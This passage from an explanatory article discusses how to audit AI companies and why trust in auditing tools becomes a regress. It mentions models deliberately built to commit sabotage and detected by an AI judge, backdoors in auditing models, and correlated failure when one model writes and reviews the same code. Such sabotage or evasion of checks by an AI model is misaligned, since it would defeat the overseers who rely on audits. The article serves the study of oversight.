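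Cotra sees a deeper problem with auditing AI companies. An auditor normally checks a clear claim against an accepted standard, but there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Cotra argues that such standards can't develop if outsiders have to rely on judgments without seeing what they are based on.

### Auditors and their tools

Auditors also depend on generators. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the assessment, and METR used them mostly for data analysis, so Claude presumably helped analyze the evidence about its own maker. Before the audit began, Treutlein and colleagues used an AI judge to measure how often each of their five models committed sabotage. The judge was one of the two benign models, and the other four were modified copies of it. Another model could check the judge, but auditors would then have to decide whether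 to trust that model.

One practical way to stop this regress is to test the auditor on cases with known answers, as Treutlein and colleagues did. People can then judge the auditor by how many saboteurs it caught, without having to trust its tools. This works only for kinds of sabotage that people know how to build into a test.

Auditors can also trace the chain back to something small enough to check completely, such as the 357-byte program from which Guix starts or the kernel of a proof checker. Language models have no such starting point. Or auditors can use tools that an attacker is unlikely to have reached, like the old compiler disks that Wheeler recommended. An auditor of one company's model could use another company's model. This guards against a backdoor in the first model, but less well against mistakes that both models make.

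Often the chain ends with people who are accountable for the result. An aviation regulator reviews the evidence that a manufacturer submits about an aircraft's software, rather than inspecting every tool used to produce it. If that evidence was false, the manufacturer may lose its approval or face a lawsuit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives independence from the company as a related reason for excluding evaluators who own its shares.

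Aviation also shortens the chain by setting lower requirements for tools that can miss errors but can't introduce them. If a code generator makes a serious error in 1 program out of 1,000, and a checking tool misses 1 error in 10, a serious error gets through in only 1 program out of 10,000. So the checking tool doesn't need to be nearly as reliable as the generator. But this calculation assumes that the two fail independently. If one language model both writes and reviews the code, it may miss the same errors it made, and the rate could be close to 1 in 1,000.
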